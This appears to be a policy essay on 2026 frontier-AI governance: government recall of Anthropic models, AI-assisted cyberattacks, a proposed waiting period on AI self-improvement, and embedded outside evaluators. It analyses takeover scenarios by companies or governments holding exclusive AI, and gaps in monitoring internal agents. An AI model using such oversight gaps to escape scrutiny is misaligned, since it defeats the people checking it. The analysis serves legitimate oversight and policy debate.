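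On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional filter, which blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside its testers and computing power for its research.

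OpenAI faced gentler pressure. According to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who those partners were. It planned a general release within weeks. OpenAI objected to making such limits the normal procedure because they kept the best tools from defenders as well as from everyone else.

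| Model | Who decided on the restriction | Who could use the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July | The Commerce Department | No customers at first; from 26 June, over 100 American organisations had Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners known to the government |

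Control over access moved from the developers towards the government in less than three months. In April a company drew up its own list of users. By the end of June, officials had approved one company's list and seen another's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that a scheme described as voluntary had made approval compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and adds that the government reportedly completed the scheme in August but declined to publish it. Without seeing the rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials apply them.

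These events support one part of the case against a company takeover. Davidson expects a government to step in before any company outgrows the world, and here a leading company took its best models off the market within hours of a single letter. But Anthropic obeyed, and officials were responding to a product on public sale. They might not learn of a stronger model that a company used only internally.

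The same events show how a government could make its own access exclusive. The directive barred only foreign nationals, so it did not forbid American agencies from using the models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA for offensive hacking work. Foreign partners also waited longer than American ones to regain access to Mythos 5. Access through a service can therefore look wide and still depend on one office in Washington. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the government could not have recalled the model in this way. Users abroad would have kept their access, but any real danger would have been permanent.

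Access can be incomplete even when everyone can buy a model. Fable 5 came with limits on its help for AI researchers, and Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who considered such concentration of capabilities harmful to humanity. AI research is the ability most likely to make a developer's lead build on itself. If a developer keeps the full version of that ability and sells a weaker one, outsiders can have excellent AI for other work and still fall behind.

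### The autumn attacks

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* says that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illicit resellers. Some victims lost the use of their services, and others had intruders in their systems.

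The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers exploited simple weaknesses that had built up over years of neglect. AI could find in minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

AI can do a lot of damage just by making existing kinds of attack cheaper. Suppose each attempt succeeds one time in 100, and AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $10. An attacker with $10,000 can then make 1,000 attempts instead of ten, and can expect ten successes instead of 0.1.

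Figures from Japan suggest a large increase there too. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. AI may have helped in many of these breaches, but the count doesn't show how many. It could also overstate the number of separate attacks, for example if many customers of one supplier reported the same break-in.

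Britain has no equally simple comparison. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* cites NCSC figures of 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. That year ended just before the autumn increase began, so the figures can serve as a baseline but don't cover the increase itself.

Several things that could have affected the number of reported attacks changed at about the same time. GLM-5.3 was a stronger open-weight model than its predecessors, and free tools that automate break-ins had appeared during the year. Resellers offered access, and victims may have become more alert to AI and more willing to report it. A before-and-after count can't separate these causes. Investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and whether the attack would have happened without it.

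Attackers who buy access from resellers may be using a closed model, even if its developer keeps the weights secret and screens customers. A ban on open-weight models would not have stopped them. Other attackers can run an open model on their own hardware, where better account checks would have no effect. How much each policy would have achieved depends on how many of the attacks came from each group.

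Anthropic's restriction probably made little difference to these attacks, since they didn't require a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Its partners had also spent the spring on hidden flaws in widely used software, while the attackers used weaknesses that organisations had left in their own systems. A head start therefore helps most if defenders can guess what attackers will do. The partners' repairs may still have prevented other attacks in the autumn.

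techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them". The Centre also warns of a widening gap between organisations that use AI to defend themselves and those with weak security. Buterin hopes that many defenders with good AI could hold off a stronger attacker, but that would require them to use it. The victims of the autumn attacks could have bought AI at least as good as the attackers', but a hospital or a small manufacturer may have nobody to run it.

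The attacks of autumn 2026 are evidence of the harm that wider access can do, at a scale from which people can recover and learn. They don't measure the danger from a sole holder of much stronger AI, because a company or government quietly preparing to seize power might cause no reported breaches until it acted. A takeover would also be a rare event with permanent effects, so a single year without one is very weak evidence of how likely it is. The fact that 2026 had attacks but no takeover therefore doesn't prove that concentrated access is safer.

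### A waiting period for self-improvement

Most of these restrictions governed outside users, but Amodei proposed one on what developers do with their own models. In September he had called for slower progress and found support among his rivals, but not from the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president called the idea a Cold War playbook.

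*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out principles for a law. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and give independent evaluators access. The government could block training or release if a model failed to meet safety standards. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

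Of the proposals, a waiting period bears most directly on an intelligence explosion. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Researchers would study the new model during that time, and a government agency could extend the wait.

The faster AI research becomes, the more such a rule slows it. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each generation. A 90-day wait after each one would reduce its output from about two generations a year to about 1.4. If automated research cuts the building time to ten days, the company could produce more than 36 generations a year without the rule, but fewer than four with it. Even a company that could build a successor instantly would be limited to about four a year, or about six with a 60-day wait.

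A company might avoid the limit by improving its AI in small steps, because the wait applies only after a large jump in capability. Fifteen improvements of 5 per cent each would slightly more than double a score, though no single one would look large. To prevent this, an agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that had gone through a full wait, rather than with the one just before it. It would also need a reliable measure of capability, which existing benchmarks only partly provide.

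#### How much of a lead it would use up

Sixty to 90 days is half to three quarters of a lead of four months, or about 120 days, which is one estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A leader that stood completely still while others advanced would lose that much of its lead each time. But the company could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, the delay is

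time lost = waiting period × (1 − 1/k)

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 10 days | 15 days | 8 to 13% |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days | 25 to 38% |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days | 45 to 68% |

The loss approaches half to three quarters only if the new model would speed up research enormously. In that case, the company would also have the strongest reason to break the rule, and everyone else would have the most reason to want it to comply.

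The four-month lead is over models that anyone can download, and it differs from a company's lead over rival laboratories. Researchers measure it between published models, but a rival laboratory may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. If open-weight models catch up, many people gain an ability that the leader already has, though most of them lack the hardware to build a successor. A rival laboratory that catches up has the chips and staff to build a successor before the leader does.

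The third difference is that the law would bind some competitors and not others. Amodei estimates in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a new model would have made a company's research ten times as fast, and the company alone had to wait, it could lose most of a two-month lead over an American rival. If both had to wait after each comparable model, the lead would stay roughly the same. The law would not bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Even the full wait of 60 to 90 days would be between a sixth and a half of Amodei's 6 to 12 months.

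If a leader waited at two large jumps a year and lost 45 days each time, it would use up a four-month lead in about 16 months, assuming the followers kept their present speed. If much of their progress comes from copying the leader, they will slow down as well, as Kokotajlo expects of Chinese developers. Waiting would be much riskier if a follower could already automate its own research and chose not to wait.

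#### What Anthropic has tried

Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research may continue. It also delayed the start of training for its next main model from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay, at least six weeks, very substantial given how close the race is. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so at least one rival showed no sign of slowing.

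Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either measure. The company chose the original date, will decide when its security is good enough, and draws the line between safety research and other research. It also listed its shares eleven days before the essay. The criticism is fair as far as proof goes. But the delay itself was probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

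The same article quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. The company gave up sales, but its staff could use the model, and rivals could not copy what the model wrote for customers. Keeping a model from the public can therefore weaken a company's market position while strengthening its research lead. The proposed waiting period does the opposite, because the company can sell the new model at once but can't yet build on it.

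### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, rejected the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Sacks argues that the plan would impose fixed costs that large developers could absorb but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan's 2026 reprint of the column).

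Fixed costs do favour large companies. An audit programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2 per cent of the income of a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that open-weight models were already closing their gap with the leaders, and that requiring federal approval could stop them. It argues for making companies liable for the harm their products do instead, because the cost then grows with the harm. Amodei wants to keep liability as well as regulation. Liability has little force, however, if a developer's mistake causes a catastrophe that destroys the courts too.

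The objection applies better to audits than to the waiting period. The waiting period wouldn't apply to a business that adapts a small model, because that business isn't building a frontier successor. It delays the companies whose AI speeds up research the most, which are currently the leaders. A newcomer would face the wait only as it approached the frontier, which is also when it would become a serious competitor. A law could reduce the harm to competition by paying for newcomers' tests and basing its threshold on measured capability rather than company size.

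According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised a different problem, that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that could make one company wait longer than another could decide who led the race. The government already used such a power in the June directive, with little explanation, which makes this a practical concern but also weakens the case for leaving things as they are. A statute could at least require published reasons, equal treatment and a right of appeal.

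Other critics think the proposal asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The proposed 90-day wait would be long enough to run many tests, but nobody can say whether it would be long enough to find a well-hidden fault in a system cleverer than its testers.

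### Outsiders inside the companies

Someone would have to check that companies kept to a waiting period. Users of a public model can report what it does, but only a developer's staff know how the company uses a model it hasn't released. Forethought therefore wanted outsiders to watch how insiders use the strongest AI, and in autumn 2026 two leading developers began to let some outsiders in.

Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment within a day. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had received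 this access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators make some of the dangers of exclusive access harder to hide. They could notice a model much stronger than anything on sale, an executive using it without the usual logs, or researchers using a new model during its waiting period. An employee might notice the same things but would risk their career by reporting them, whereas reporting is an evaluator's job.

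Evaluators can warn the public about a developer's model, but they do not give anyone else the power that comes with it and can't provide the public with a comparable model for its defence. With six evaluators and about 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, each evaluator would also have about 5,000 agents to watch. They will have to rely on samples and on automated monitors, many of which the company has built.

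Secrecy further limits the commitments. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises them but finds that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, because both want to protect their intellectual property. The public is therefore least likely to see the evidence that would best show whether a lead had begun to compound, as was also the case with METR's earlier study of Anthropic.

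Sacks also disputes METR's independence. Townhall quotes him as saying it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Several evaluators with different funders would be harder to dismiss or influence than one, which is an advantage of OpenAI's arrangement. Government inspectors would have different loyalties, but they would answer to an institution that might want the AI for itself. They would therefore work better alongside private evaluators than as a replacement for them.

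Both companies gave the evaluators access voluntarily. A developer close to a decisive advantage could therefore end or narrow that access when it had the most to hide. Amodei's proposed law would take that choice away from the company, provided the government was willing to enforce it.
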